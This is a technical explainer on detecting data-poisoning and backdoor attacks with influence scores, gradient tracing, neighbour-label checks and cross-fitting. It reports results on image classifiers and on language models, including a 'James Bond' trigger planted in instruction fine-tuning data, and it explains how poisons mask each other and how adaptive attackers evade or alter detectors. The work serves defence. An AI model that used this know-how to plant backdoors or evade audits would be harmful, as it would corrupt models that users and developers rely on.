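They also present an algorithm that always finds the best set when the model has a single coefficient. Removing a set changes that coefficient by exactly W/G, where W is the sum of input times residual over the removed points and G is the sum of squared inputs over the remaining points. A set can therefore have a large effect either because W is large or because G, the curvature that remains without the set, is small.

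Four made-up points are enough to show how the search works. B and C are identical copies with high leverage and small residuals.

| Point | Input | Residual | Input × residual | Input² | Effect of removal alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3/9 = 0.33 |
| B | 2 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 4 | 1.9/6 = 0.32 |
| C | 2 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 4 | 1.9/6 = 0.32 |
| D | 1 | −6.8 | −6.8 | 1 | −6.8/9 = −0.76 |

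The auditor wants the two points whose removal lowers the coefficient most. Greedy search removes A first and then one of the copies, for an effect of 4.9/5 = 0.98. Removing both copies instead would have an effect of 3.8/2 = 1.9.

Konrad and Kuschnig's algorithm keeps a guess η for the largest achievable effect. It scores each point as (input × residual) + η × input², selects the two points with the highest scores, and replaces η with the effect of removing them. Starting from η = 0, it selects A and B, which gives η = 0.98. The scores are now 3.98 for A and 5.82 for each copy, so it selects B and C, and η becomes 1.9. The next round selects the same pair, and the search stops. This works because removing a set has an effect larger than η exactly when W − ηG is positive. Unlike W/G, that expression is a sum of separate contributions from the points, so the points with the highest scores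 maximize it.

The method takes only a few passes through the data, but it doesn't work for the spam filter. The result is exact only for a single coefficient, estimated after removing the influence of all other variables, and only if that removal is held fixed when points are deleted. There is no such formula for a prediction that depends on thousands of coefficients. Hu and colleagues note that a problem closely related to the general one in linear regression is NP-hard, so a fast method that always works is unlikely.

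Even an exact search would not identify poisons by itself, because every dataset has a most influential set of each size, whether or not anyone has attacked it.

### Scoring groups of suspects

The auditor doesn't need to search all sets, because strong masking requires poisons that act on the model in similar ways. That suggests looking for similar points first and scoring them together:

1. Look for identical inputs, ignoring their labels, and keep one of each. Flag any that appear with conflicting labels.
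2. Cluster the remaining inputs that are nearly the same, using the features that the model sees.
3. Score each cluster with one Newton step for the whole group.
4. Retrain without the highest-scoring clusters, one cluster at a time, and check the prediction.

Step 1 removes the masking but doesn't undo the attack. If the auditor merges ten copies into one and retrains, the filter still predicts +0.8 for the target. The remaining copy has a RIF of 1.8, and the auditor can find it as before. Merging also removes legitimate repetition, such as a newsletter that a thousand people received, so the auditor may want to use the merged data only for the audit.

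An attacker can avoid step 1 by changing a few words in each copy. Suppose two poisons each supply 9 units of curvature, as before, but have a similarity of 0.9, where 1 means identical and features are weighted as the clean data would weight them. Removing both lowers the target's prediction by 1.89, but their RIFs sum to only 0.36, about a fifth of that. At a similarity of 0.5, the summed RIFs are still only 55% of the effect of removing both, so the clusters need to be fairly loose.

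Cross-leverage can badly understate how similar two poisons are, although it is easy to compute once the auditor has inverted the Hessian. In the example with a similarity of 0.9, the cross-leverage between the two poisons in the poisoned model is only a third of their leverage. The poisons add so much curvature in the direction they share that H⁻¹ gives that direction little weight, so their differences count for relatively more. Ordinary distance between feature vectors doesn't have this problem. The auditor can also group emails by sender or account, as Lin and colleagues did with reviewers.

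The Newton step in step 3 can reuse the inverse of the full Hessian. For a cluster of 50 emails in a least-squares filter, the only new inverse is (I − M)⁻¹, which is a 50 × 50 matrix. The same shortcut works for logistic regression if each point is weighted by its curvature, but then, as with single points, the step doesn't account for how the removal changes the remaining emails' curvature. That change may be large when the cluster has flipped a prediction, so retraining matters more here than for ordinary suspects.

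Twenty legitimate emails in Portuguese could also have a large group effect, so the auditor should compare each cluster with others of the same size and read the emails before deleting them.

The clustering can miss poisons that don't resemble each other. This is less of a concern if there are only a few of them, because the 2025 theorem shows that low cross-leverage keeps their summed RIFs close to the Newton step. But weak interactions add up, so with cross-leverages of up to 0.01 and no leverage above 0.09, the theorem only covers groups of up to about 45 points. A group of 100 loosely related poisons could fall outside both the clusters and the theorem.

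Random subsets are a better choice against such an attacker because the method doesn't rely on the poisons resembling each other. The computation is manageable for a small logistic regression. At the ratio Lin and colleagues used for 20 poisons among about 50,000 images, finding 100 among 10,000 emails would take about 10,600 training runs, or roughly three hours at one second each.

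## Using influence scores on deep networks and language models

In most deep networks the loss isn't convex, and the Hessian is far too large to invert. ResNet-18, a small image classifier, has about 11 million parameters, so its Hessian has over 100 trillion entries and would take roughly 500 terabytes to store. Auditors therefore use approximations, which estimate something different from the removal effect.

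### What the score estimates in a network

The derivation of the influence score assumes that training reaches a single minimum. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that a network with more parameters than it needs has many minima, and that training usually stops before reaching any of them. The parameters that retraining produces can also depend more on the random starting point than on the deleted example, a problem that Juhan Bae and colleagues identified and that *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes.

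The Hessian itself can also mislead. If the loss curves slightly downward in some direction, with a curvature of −0.01, dividing by it predicts a large move the wrong way. Most methods therefore replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix

G = J₁ᵀC₁J₁ + … + JₙᵀCₙJₙ

where Jᵢ says how the network's outputs on point i respond to each parameter, and Cᵢ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. This keeps the curvature of the loss and drops the curvature of the network. For the usual classification loss, G never curves downward. It can still be flat, so the methods add a small amount λ of curvature in every direction, called damping. The score becomes

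∇fᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ gᵢ

For logistic regression, G equals H because the output is linear in the parameters. For a network, the score estimates how the parameters would move if point i had a different weight and a penalty kept them close to their trained values. Retraining from scratch can give a different answer, so an auditor has more reason to retrain before trusting a score for a network than for logistic regression.

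### Inverting the matrix approximately

G is as large as H, so it needs approximating too. EK-FAC treats the network's layers as independent, which leaves one block of G for each layer. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has a trillion entries. Each training point's gradient in this layer is the product of the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. If those two are statistically independent, the block splits into two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, one for the inputs and one for the output gradients, and inverting these inverts the whole block. EK-FAC keeps the directions these matrices give but remeasures the curvature along each one, which corrects part of the error.

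The method works on large models but still takes a lot of computation. *IF-GUIDE*, a 2025 paper on toxic language by Coalson, Bae and colleagues, reports that scoring a billion tokens with a billion-parameter Llama model takes 145 hours on one H100 processor. Others have used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters.

DataInf, which Thota and Nilizadeh used to audit summarisation models, takes a different shortcut. It is designed for fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. The curvature matrix, with damping included, is an average of one simple matrix per training point. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of each simple matrix directly, so DataInf averages the inverses instead of inverting the average. The two results can differ a lot. If two points have curvatures of 1 and 9 in some direction, the inverse of the average is 0.2 and the average of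 the inverses is 0.56.

### Why the leverage correction is hard to carry over

In principle, each training point has a leverage in a network with one output, given by the logistic regression formula with Jᵢ in place of the input and G + λI in place of H. But computing these leverages requires solving a huge linear system separately for each training point. A classifier with many classes needs a matrix of leverages for each point, and a language model has an output for every word in its vocabulary at every position in the text.

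Damping alone can also make the correction too small. The single mislabelled copy in the least-squares spam filter supplies 9 of the 10 units of curvature in its own direction, so the correction should multiply its score by 10. If the auditor adds 10 units of damping to make the inversion stable, the estimated leverage falls to 9/20, or 0.45, and the correction multiplies the score by only about 1.8.

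*Targeted Fine-Tuning of DNN-Based Receivers via Influence Functions* (2025) applies a correction of this type to a network that decodes radio signals. It takes the factor from Zou and colleagues and uses an inverse Hessian that keeps only some directions. But it uses the point's self-influence where it should use the leverage. If that self-influence is computed from loss gradients, as it usually is, it will be tiny for a well-fitted poison. In the logistic filter with the made-up word, the copy's leverage was 0.82, but its self-influence was only about 0.04. The correction would therefore change the copy's score by less than 5%, when it should multiply the score by 5.7.

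An auditor can still use RIF on a suspect network by freezing all but the last layer, much as Rubinstein and Hopkins did in most of their tests. The correction is then easy to compute, but it can't show how a poison changed the earlier layers.

### Tracing gradients through training

TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2020, needs no Hessian. It follows the training run and credits each training point with the changes it caused. When a training step uses point i with learning rate η, the parameters move by −ηgᵢ, so the loss on a test input falls by about η times the dot product of the two gradients. Adding these up over training gives

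TracInᵢ = Σ ηₜ gᵢ(t) · g_test(t)

A positive score means that training on the point lowered the loss on the test input. The more common version saves a few checkpoints during training and computes the product for every training point at each one. Replacing the test input with the training point itself gives a self-influence score, which *DiffInf* (2026) uses to choose facial images for correction.

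Looking back through training helps detect a mislabelled copy because its residual is larger early on. If the least-squares spam filter starts with all its weights at zero, the copy's residual falls from 1 at the first checkpoint to 0.2 at the end. TracIn also suffers less from masking, because it doesn't estimate the effect of removing one copy while the other stays. Two identical copies have the same gradient at every checkpoint and get the same score. However, the score describes one training run and doesn't estimate what the model would have learned without the point.

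An early comparison suggests that tracing can find poisons where influence functions fail. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, K and Søgaard (2021) compared the methods on two small sets of handwriting images. They took 1,000 images of the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST, added a trigger to 100 of the zeros, and relabelled those as ones. They did much the same with about 800 images of the letters A and B from CoMNIST. They trained 20 networks on each set, averaged the scores, and checked whether the poisons had more influence on triggered test images than the clean training images did.

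Every method passed on MNIST, but only TracIn and the cosine of the angle between the training and test gradients passed on CoMNIST. Influence functions and the dot product of the same two gradients failed there. The cosine is the dot product divided by the lengths of the gradients, so the poisons probably had short gradients. The test was lenient because it compared averages and didn't measure how many poisons would rank near the top.

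K and Søgaard also found that many of the scores depended heavily on chance. They trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting parameters and correlated the two networks' scores.

| Method | Correlation on MNIST | Correlation on CoMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Actual leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Influence functions | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| TracIn with checkpoints | 0.78 | 0.79 |
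| Gradient cosine | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The first row is the most troubling for an auditor because even the exact effect of deleting one image in one training run barely predicts its effect in another, presumably because a single image usually matters less than the random start. Averaging over 20 networks made TracIn more stable but left influence functions with a correlation near zero.

Newer results also show that the random seed affects influence scores. At ICLR 2026, Panda and colleagues reported how consistent several scores were across seeds, with 1 as the ideal. Influence functions reached 0.57, TracIn 0.56, and TRAK, another influence method, 0.74. Panda and colleagues' own f-INE score, which compares a point's effect with the variation expected from chance alone, reached 0.94.

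### The low-loss penalty

Hammoudeh and Lowd explained in 2022 why small gradients hide poisons. Detectors developed since their study and the 2021 comparison tend to use EK-FAC, which only approximates the inverse Hessian and so doesn't remove the problem Hammoudeh and Lowd found.

In Hammoudeh and Lowd's experiment with frogs, aeroplanes and handwritten zeros, the planted zeros had training losses several orders of magnitude below those of the photographs. By the chain rule, a point's gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to the output, times the slope of the output with respect to the parameters. The first factor shrinks as the fit improves. They prove that for a model with one output and a squared or logistic loss, a lower loss always makes this factor smaller. Multiplying by the gradient therefore shrinks the scores of the points that the model fits best, an effect they call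 the low-loss penalty.

Their remedy is to divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. Applied to TracIn with checkpoints, this gives a score they call GAS, for gradient aggregated similarity:

GASᵢ = Σ ηₜ cos(gᵢ(t), g_test(t))

In the experiment with the zeros, all the normalised scores consistently put zeros in the top five places, which none of the original scores did. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every poison ranks above every clean image, rose up to 25-fold.

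They also tried normalising each layer separately. In one of their networks, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length, so without this, a poison that acted mainly on the middle layers could go unnoticed.

The low-loss penalty resembles the way high leverage suppresses a score, since in both cases the model fits the poison closely, which makes the poison's gradient small. But in least squares, RIF corrects for this by replacing the fitted residual with the deleted residual, whereas normalising keeps only the residual's sign.

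The difference shows up when there are several copies. Suppose all the emails in the spam filter have inputs of the same length. With one copy of the target, the normalised scores are proportional to the cross-leverages with the target, which are 0.9 for the copy and 0.2 for the clean email. With ten copies, the cross-leverages fall to 0.099 for each copy and 0.022 for the clean email, so each copy still scores 4.5 times as high as the clean email. RIF can't do this, because it corrects only for each copy's own leverage. Hammoudeh and Lowd proposed the normalisation with such groups in mind.

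But a normalised score no longer estimates the effect of removing a training example. If the earlier filter with one copy also had a clean email with a cross-leverage of 0.22 and a deleted residual of 0.01, removing that email would move the target's prediction by 0.0022. Its normalised score would still be higher than that of the other clean email, whose removal would move the prediction by 0.286. Normalising is useful for listing suspects, but retraining is needed to show which of them matter.

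### Finding the target and the poisons together

The normalised scores are also the basis of Hammoudeh and Lowd's search for the target when nobody has reported an error. For each input that an attacker might care about, the auditor does the following:

1. Compute the GAS score of every training point for that input.
2. Subtract the median score and divide by a measure of spread that a few extreme values can't distort.
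3. Take the κ-th largest result, where κ is a small number that the auditor chooses.
4. Rank the inputs by this value and treat the top one as the likely target.
5. Delete the training points whose results exceed a cut-off, retrain, and repeat until the prediction for the target changes.

They tested this on two backdoor attacks and two attacks on single targets. The attack with the smallest proportion of poisoned data planted 50 poisons among 67,349 sentences to change how RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, classified the sentiment of a phrase. The targets ranked almost perfectly in three of the four attacks. In the fourth, which altered images slightly and left their labels correct, the target's average rank was better than 1.25.

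The table shows the deletion step for known targets chosen at random.

| Attack | Success before | Poisons deleted | Clean data deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in speech recognition | 99.8% | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Backdoor in an image classifier | 90.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% |
| Poisoned text for one phrase | 97.9% | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| Correctly labelled image poisons | 77.9% | 65.1% | 0.02% |

The procedure keeps deleting data until the prediction changes, so the attack was certain to fail on every chosen target, and it did. There is better evidence that the procedure works. It removed little clean data, barely changed test accuracy, and weakened the attack on inputs it had not been run on. After cleaning for a single target, the success rate across all targets fell from 100% to 4.7% for the speech backdoor and from 90.5% to 11.9% for the image backdoor.

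The method is less useful against a single poison. Hammoudeh and Lowd warn that an attack with fewer than κ poisons is much harder to detect. An auditor can set κ to 1, but then an input that legitimately depends on one unusual training example could look like a target.

### Δ-Influence

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, start from one test input that the model is known to get wrong. They change that input in several ways, recompute the EK-FAC scores, and flag the training points whose influence collapses each time. The method has five steps:

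1. Pair the affected image with a random new label and change the image itself with a standard operation, such as a blur, a rotation or a shift in colour.
2. For every training point, subtract its original influence on the test input from its influence on the changed version.
3. Repeat with other random labels and image changes.
4. Flag a training point if its score drops below a threshold under nearly all of the changes. Allowing one exception usually worked well.
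5. Delete the flagged points and retrain.

The label change is easiest to understand on its own. Let z be the network's raw outputs, one per class, let a be the class that the model predicted, and let b be the random new label. With the usual classification loss, and with signs chosen so that a positive score means support for the given label, the score of training point i changes by

∇(z_a − z_b)ᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

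This estimates how removing point i would change the gap between the two outputs. A negative value means the gap would shrink without the point, so the point supports the wrong prediction against class b. With two classes, the change would rank the training points exactly as the plain influence score does. With ten or a hundred classes, each random label gives a new comparison, and the method flags a point only if it supports the wrong prediction in almost all of them.

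Clean examples of the predicted class can also pass that test, and changing the image helps exclude them. In one attack on CIFAR10's 50,000 training images, changing only the label found every poison, with 6.3% precision. Changing only the image raised precision to 28.9% but found just 26.4% of the poisons. Making both changes found every poison, with 13.3% precision.

Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR10 and on CIFAR100, which has a hundred classes, and used three attacks:

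- BadNet puts a small patch in the corner of some images and changes their labels.
- The frequency trigger also changes labels, but spreads a faint pattern over the whole image.
- Witches' Brew alters images imperceptibly and leaves their labels correct.

| Data and attack | Poisons | Plain EK-FAC, precision | Plain EK-FAC, recall | Δ-Influence, precision | Δ-Influence, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
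| CIFAR10, frequency trigger | 500 | 2.9% | 100% | 13.3% | 100% |
| CIFAR10, Witches' Brew | 500 | 0.8% | 17.4% | 3.3% | 19.4% |
| CIFAR10, BadNet | 500 | 2.8% | 67.1% | 17.6% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR100, frequency trigger | 125 | 0.9% | 96.8% | 2.9% | 100% |
| CIFAR100, Witches' Brew | 125 | 0.4% | 47.2% | 2.1% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR100, BadNet | 350 | 3.2% | 70.0% | 37.3% | 96.9% |

Precision is low throughout, but the methods differ enough to matter in practice. Going by the figures for the frequency trigger on CIFAR10, plain EK-FAC flagged about 17,000 images, a third of the training set, while Δ-Influence flagged about 3,800. For Witches' Brew on CIFAR10, plain EK-FAC was no more precise than picking images at random, which would find a poison 1% of the time.

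The comparison also included TRAK and three detectors that don't use influence: activation clustering, spectral signatures and a frequency-based detector. Li and colleagues counted a method as successful if the attack worked less than 5% of the time after deletion and retraining. Δ-Influence succeeded in all six cases, while the next best methods, plain EK-FAC and activation clustering, succeeded in three each. In their results, Δ-Influence also had the highest precision in every case but one, although Li and colleagues claim it did in all six. The exception was Witches' Brew with CIFAR10, where the frequency-based detector had a higher precision, 10.2%, and found 93.6% of the poisons.

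In that case Δ-Influence found only 97 of the 500 poisons, yet deleting everything it flagged stopped the attack. Deleting the other 403 poisons instead left the attack fully effective. Li and colleagues conclude that a few poisons cause nearly all of the effect in Witches' Brew. They may be right, but at 3.3% precision the flagged set also contained about 2,800 clean images, while the other set contained none. If many of those clean images supported the wrong prediction, deleting them could have helped stop the attack. Deleting the 97 poisons alone, or the 2,800 clean images alone, would show whether it did.

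The third dataset was Imagenette, a small collection of larger photographs. Plain EK-FAC also stopped all three attacks there, but it deleted more clean images than Δ-Influence and lowered the model's accuracy more. With the BadNet patch, accuracy was 68.7% after cleaning with EK-FAC and 79.7% with Δ-Influence. Using five affected test images instead of one raised the precision of Δ-Influence from 49.0% to 66.7%, but using ten raised it hardly any further.

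Starting from a known poison in the training data worked less reliably than starting from a wrong prediction. Against Witches' Brew on CIFAR10, starting from a known poison found 8.4% of the poisons, and the attack still worked.

Li and colleagues tuned the thresholds of all the detectors on a small validation set to balance detection against false alarms. This tuning requires examples of known poisons, which an auditor may not have. The attacks they tested all used more than a hundred poisons, so the benchmark doesn't show whether Δ-Influence would find a single mislabelled copy.

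### Poisoned instructions

*Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models. The attack replaces people's names in some fine-tuning examples with "James Bond" and changes the answers to positive, so that the model learns to associate the name with positive sentiment. Li computes each training example's average EK-FAC influence on a set of test sentences, then reverses the meaning of the sentences and computes it again. An ordinary example's influence should change sign, while a poisoned example's should stay strong and keep its sign because the trigger name is still there.

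This hardly worked with a single way of reversing the meaning. Li fine-tuned a small T5 model on 50,000 examples, about 2% of them poisoned. The method flagged 653 examples, of which 23 were poisons. This 3.5% precision is less than twice what random choice would give.

Li then combined six transformations of three types, which swap words for their opposites, rephrase the sentence or change its grammar. In a test on 1,000 examples with 33 poisons, flagging the examples whose influence varied most across the transformations found all 33 with 66% precision. Requiring the types of transformation to agree found 91% of the poisons with no false alarms. When Li set the thresholds with two types and tested on the third, precision averaged 79% and recall 96%.

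This is a large improvement, but the reason for it is unclear. The original idea was that a poison's influence stays the same when the meaning changes, but the better-performing rule flags examples whose influence changes a lot. Li suggests that different transformations interact differently with the trigger, but doesn't test this separately.

Li next removed the 50 examples with the most variable influence and fine-tuned again. Li describes these as about 3% of the data, but 50 out of 1,000 is 5%. At 66% precision, about 17 were clean. On the tasks where the attack had worked, the share of positive answers returned to the level of a model trained on clean data. The attack had done little damage, however, raising the share of positive answers over all 32 test tasks from 62.1% to 64.4%. Accuracy on the tasks Li chose for measuring it was 56.5% with clean data, with poisoned data and after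 the removal.

A second experiment had a clearer effect to remove. Li poisoned 1% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so that a model with 1.3 billion parameters would answer "James Bond always wins." when the input contained the name. Six of the ten highest-ranked examples were poisons, but only 15 of the top 100 were. After Li deleted those 100 and retrained, the phrase disappeared and accuracy on the problems stayed the same. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so about 60 poisons must have remained. This result is surprising because Li removed only a fifth of the poisons, while Lin and colleagues found that a backdoor in an image classifier survived the loss of half its poisons. Retraining after deleting 100 random examples would show whether the ranking was responsible for the result.

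Simpler rankings did badly. None of the 1,000 training examples with the highest loss were poisons, as one would expect if the model had fitted the poisons well. On TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, Li ran short of memory for the full method and used a plain cut-off on the influence scores instead. With 5% of the data poisoned, the cut-off caught every poison, but its precision was 5.9%, which means it flagged about 85% of the data.

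Panda and colleagues also looked for poisoned instructions in a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. They planted examples meant to make it negative about a chosen subject, such as Joe Biden or abortion. Their f-INE score found a larger share of the poisons among the most influential examples than LESS, an earlier gradient-based method, and varied less between runs.

### Toxic text in ordinary training data

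Standard scores can also miss harmful text that nobody planted. Coalson and colleagues trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on a billion tokens of web text. They used EK-FAC to score each training document by its average influence on a set of toxic completions, deleted the highest-scoring documents and retrained the model from scratch.

Deleting up to 10% of the data lowered the toxicity of the model's output by at most 10%. Deleting half lowered it by 33%, but the model became clearly worse at predicting text. A filter that used a toxicity classifier instead of influence cut the toxicity measure by 39%, from 0.557 to 0.339, and the model remained about as fluent as before.

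Coalson and colleagues trace the failure to two features of the standard score. High-scoring documents are often full of common words and punctuation, which influence any text the model writes, toxic or not. When a document has one toxic sentence among thousands of harmless words, its score mostly reflects the harmless words. They therefore subtract each document's influence on harmless completions and score every token separately. During training, they penalise the model for predicting the selected tokens, which make up at most 2% of the data. This reduced the toxicity measure to 0.101.

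An auditor looking for poisons could use both changes. Subtracting the influence on ordinary inputs would lower the rank of examples that affect everything, and scoring tokens would help find a short planted phrase in a long document. Both take more computation, but scores from a smaller model can replace those from a larger one. Coalson and colleagues cut the 145 hours to 7.5 with that substitution and faster arithmetic.

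### Attackers who know the detector

Of these detectors, only Hammoudeh and Lowd's has a published test against an attacker who knew how it worked. In their first test, the attacker planted a backdoor in images that already had little influence on the target according to GAS. The area under the precision-recall curve fell by 7%, to 0.93. In the second, the attacker altered correctly labeled images, adjusting the changes both to mislead the classifier and to keep the GAS score low. The area fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and the target's average rank worsened from 1.16 to 1.28.

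Those losses are small, but an attacker with more computing power might do better. Computing the GAS score during the attack needed so much memory that Hammoudeh and Lowd had to use fewer poisons and fewer practice networks, and the attack's success rate dropped from 77.9% to 64.3%.

Li and colleagues tested Δ-Influence only on existing attacks that nobody had adapted to it, and Li did the same with the instruction detector. The reported precision and recall therefore measure how well the methods detect attackers who don't respond to the audit. An attacker might also target the scores themselves. *Influence Attributions can be Systematically Altered by Model Manipulation* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2026) shows that someone who can make small changes to a model can manipulate its influence attributions.

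## Checks that do not use influence scores

A mislabelled copy of the target can get a low influence score because the trained model fits it closely. The poison can also leave traces that don't depend on that fit. For example, the copy's label may differ from the labels of similar emails, and a model trained without the copy will get its label badly wrong. Checks based on these traces are mostly simpler than influence methods, and some don't need a trained model.

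The published detection rates for these checks are for other kinds of poison, so we have to reason about the mislabelled copy from the spam-filter example.

### Comparing the data with a known target

If the auditor knows the target, the quickest check is to measure the distance from every training input to the target and read the nearest ones. An exact copy has distance zero, so it ranks first regardless of its leverage or the number of other copies. With 10,000 emails and 3,000 features, this takes about 30 million multiplications, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. Changing a few words in the copy would barely increase its distance from the target.

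The auditor should compare the network's features as well as the raw inputs. In a feature collision attack, for example, the attacker slightly alters correctly labelled photographs of frogs until the network's features for them are close to its features for one photograph of an aeroplane. After training on these images, the network classifies the aeroplane as a frog. The altered photographs still look like ordinary frogs to a person, but in feature space each is almost a copy of the aeroplane photograph with the label "frog".

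This check misses poisons that don't resemble the target even in feature space. Goldblum and colleagues describe the Witches' Brew attack, which instead matches the poisons' gradients to the gradient that would make the model misclassify the target. In a backdoor attack, the target may have nothing in common with the poisons except the trigger.

### Neighbours' labels

Without a known target, the auditor can compare each training point with the points around it:

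1. Compute a list of features for every training input.
2. Find each point's k nearest neighbours, not counting the point itself.
3. Find the most common label among them.
4. Flag the point if its own label is different.

Comparing all pairs of 10,000 emails with 3,000 features takes about 150 billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. Much larger datasets need an approximate search.

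Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) tested this check in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, and it did very well. They used CIFAR-10 photographs and ran 16 feature collision attacks with 50 poisons each and 102 convex polytope attacks with 5 poisons each. In a convex polytope attack, several poisons surround the target in feature space. They compared the check with two outlier detectors and with removing images at random.

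| Method | Collision poisons removed | Clean images removed | Polytope poisons removed | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' labels | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |
| Distance from the class average | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |
| One-class support vector machine | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 114 of 510 | 7.1% |
| Random removal | 84 of 800 | 10.0% | 47 of 510 | 10.0% |

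All the attacks failed after the neighbour check, but most of the images it flagged were clean. It flagged about 300 clean images, or 0.6% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and each attack used only 50 poisons, so precision was about 14%. The features came from networks trained only on clean data. An auditor who has only the poisoned network may get worse results, because training may have moved the poisons' features towards those of their labelled class.

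The choice of k matters when there are several poisons, because they are each other's nearest neighbours and vote for the same wrong label. Peri and colleagues argue that k should be more than twice the number of poisons, so that the surrounding clean points outvote them. The auditor doesn't know that number, but a large k is fairly safe. They recommend a value between one and two times the size of the largest class. When k was much larger, the check removed too many clean images and accuracy fell. If the target belongs to a rare class, there may be too few clean neighbours to outvote the poisons. In their tests, repeating the examples of small classes until all classes were the same size fixed this.

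An auditor can also correct suspicious labels instead of deleting the points. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) gave each point the most common label among its k nearest neighbours whenever the majority was large enough, with k chosen using a small set of trusted data. The paper tested this on linear classifiers trained on 100 points from each of three datasets, after an attacker chose 20% of the labels and flipped them. Without the defence, the flips multiplied the error by 2.8 on breast cancer data, 6.0 on handwritten digits and 4.5 on spam. With it, the error stayed close to that of a model trained on clean data. When there was no attack, relabelling made the classifiers slightly worse.

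These results are encouraging because the mislabelled copy is much like a feature collision, but the check works only if the target lies among examples of its own class. A made-up word gives the copy high leverage in the logistic filter but changes only one of thousands of features, so the copy's nearest neighbours are probably the spam emails it otherwise resembles, and even k = 3 would expose it. With ten copies, each would have the other nine as neighbours, so k = 21 would give nine votes for the wrong label and twelve against.

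A phishing email that imitates a bank's newsletter would be harder to catch, because its nearest neighbours may be real newsletters with the same label. The check can also wrongly flag a clean email that resembles nothing else in the data, such as the only Portuguese one, because its nearest neighbours are unrelated emails with arbitrary labels.

### Near-duplicates with conflicting labels

The duplicate search that counters masking can also reveal almost identical emails with different labels, which are suspicious wherever they lie in the data. Finding exact duplicates takes one pass through the dataset, while finding near-duplicates takes about as much computation as the neighbour check.

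A conflict appears only if the training data also contains a correctly labelled copy of the target. In the least-squares spam filter, that copy would be enough to stop a single poison. The correct and mislabelled copies each add 9 units of curvature and push the prediction in opposite directions, so it rises from −1 only to −0.05 and the filter still blocks the email. A second mislabelled copy raises it to +0.29. In general, if the clean model predicts −1 for the target, the attack succeeds only when the mislabelled copies outnumber the correct ones.

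The check is therefore most useful against repeated poisons aimed at a common input, such as an email from a large spam campaign. An auditor should settle these conflicts by reading the email rather than by majority vote, because the attacker's label would win the vote in exactly the cases where the attack works.

### Loss under a model trained without the point

The copy's fitted residual is only 0.2, but a model trained without the copy has a residual of 2. For least squares, the auditor can compute this deleted residual from the leverage. For other models, including deep networks, cross-fitting gives an approximation:

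1. Merge duplicates and near-duplicates.
2. Divide the training data at random into five parts, called folds.
3. Train a model on four folds and compute the loss of every point in the fifth.
4. Repeat until each fold has been left out once.
5. Rank the points by this out-of-fold loss.

This takes five training runs regardless of the number of points, and it needs no Hessian. It also works for the logistic filter where a clean spam email shares the made-up word, a case where RIF gave misleading results. The copy's loss rises from 0.15 in the poisoned model to about 2.3 in a model trained without the copy.

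Honest labelling mistakes also have a high out-of-fold loss. To separate them from a high-leverage poison, the auditor can subtract each point's loss in the ordinary model from its out-of-fold loss. In the least-squares filter, where the loss is half the squared residual, the copy's loss rises from 0.02 to about 2. An honestly mislabelled email with leverage 0.1 and the same deleted residual already has a loss of 1.62 in the ordinary model, so its loss rises by only 0.38. But ranking by this difference would miss a poison that the model doesn't fit well, so it makes sense to look at the ranking by out-of-fold loss too. Rare honest emails remain a problem for both rankings, as they are for RIF.

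Duplicates have to be merged first because copies can mask each other. If two copies land in different folds, each copy's out-of-fold model has trained on the other, and the residual falls back to about 0.2. With five random folds, this happens about four times in five. Repeating the procedure with ten random splits gives about a 90% chance that both copies share a fold at least once, but this doesn't help against a larger group, since ten copies have almost no chance of all landing in one fold. Keeping emails from the same sender in the same fold helps guard against copies that merging missed.

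Cross-fitting is suited to finding wrong labels that the rest of the data contradicts. It misses backdoor poisons when other poisons with the same trigger are in the training folds, since the model can learn the trigger from those. It also misses clean-label poisons if the model trained without them agrees with their labels.

### Outlying features

Some poisons have strange inputs. An attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible with a few points tends to push their features to extremes, because that moves a linear model furthest. Paudice and colleagues, in their paper on anomaly detection, filter out such points with a small set of trusted data:

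1. Divide the trusted points by label.
2. Measure how far each trusted point lies from others with the same label.
3. Set a threshold that 99% of the trusted points fall below.
4. Remove any new training point whose distance from the trusted points with its label exceeds the threshold.

They tried five ways of measuring this distance. One of the least compute-intensive uses the distance to the nearest of 20 randomly chosen trusted points, so the computation per new point doesn't depend on how much trusted data there is.

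On handwritten 1s and 7s, optimised poisons amounting to 20% of the training set raised the classifier's error from 3.7% to 39.1%, and the filter brought it down to 7.0%. On spam, the same kind of attack raised the error from 11.2% to 19.5%, and the filter lowered it to 11.6%. The filter helped less against flipped labels, where the inputs were real emails and only their labels were wrong. With the labels flipped on 20% of the spam data, it lowered the error from 18.0% to 14.9%.

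The mislabelled copy is also a real email, so this check would catch it only if the target is unusual for the label the attacker gave it. A related check is to rank the data by leverage, because a single copy needs high leverage to flip a confidently classified target. In a least-squares model with 1,000 coefficients, the leverages sum to 1,000, so at most 1,111 emails can have leverage 0.9 or more. Adding more copies lowers the leverage of each one, but it doesn't change their distances from trusted data, which the auditor can measure instead.

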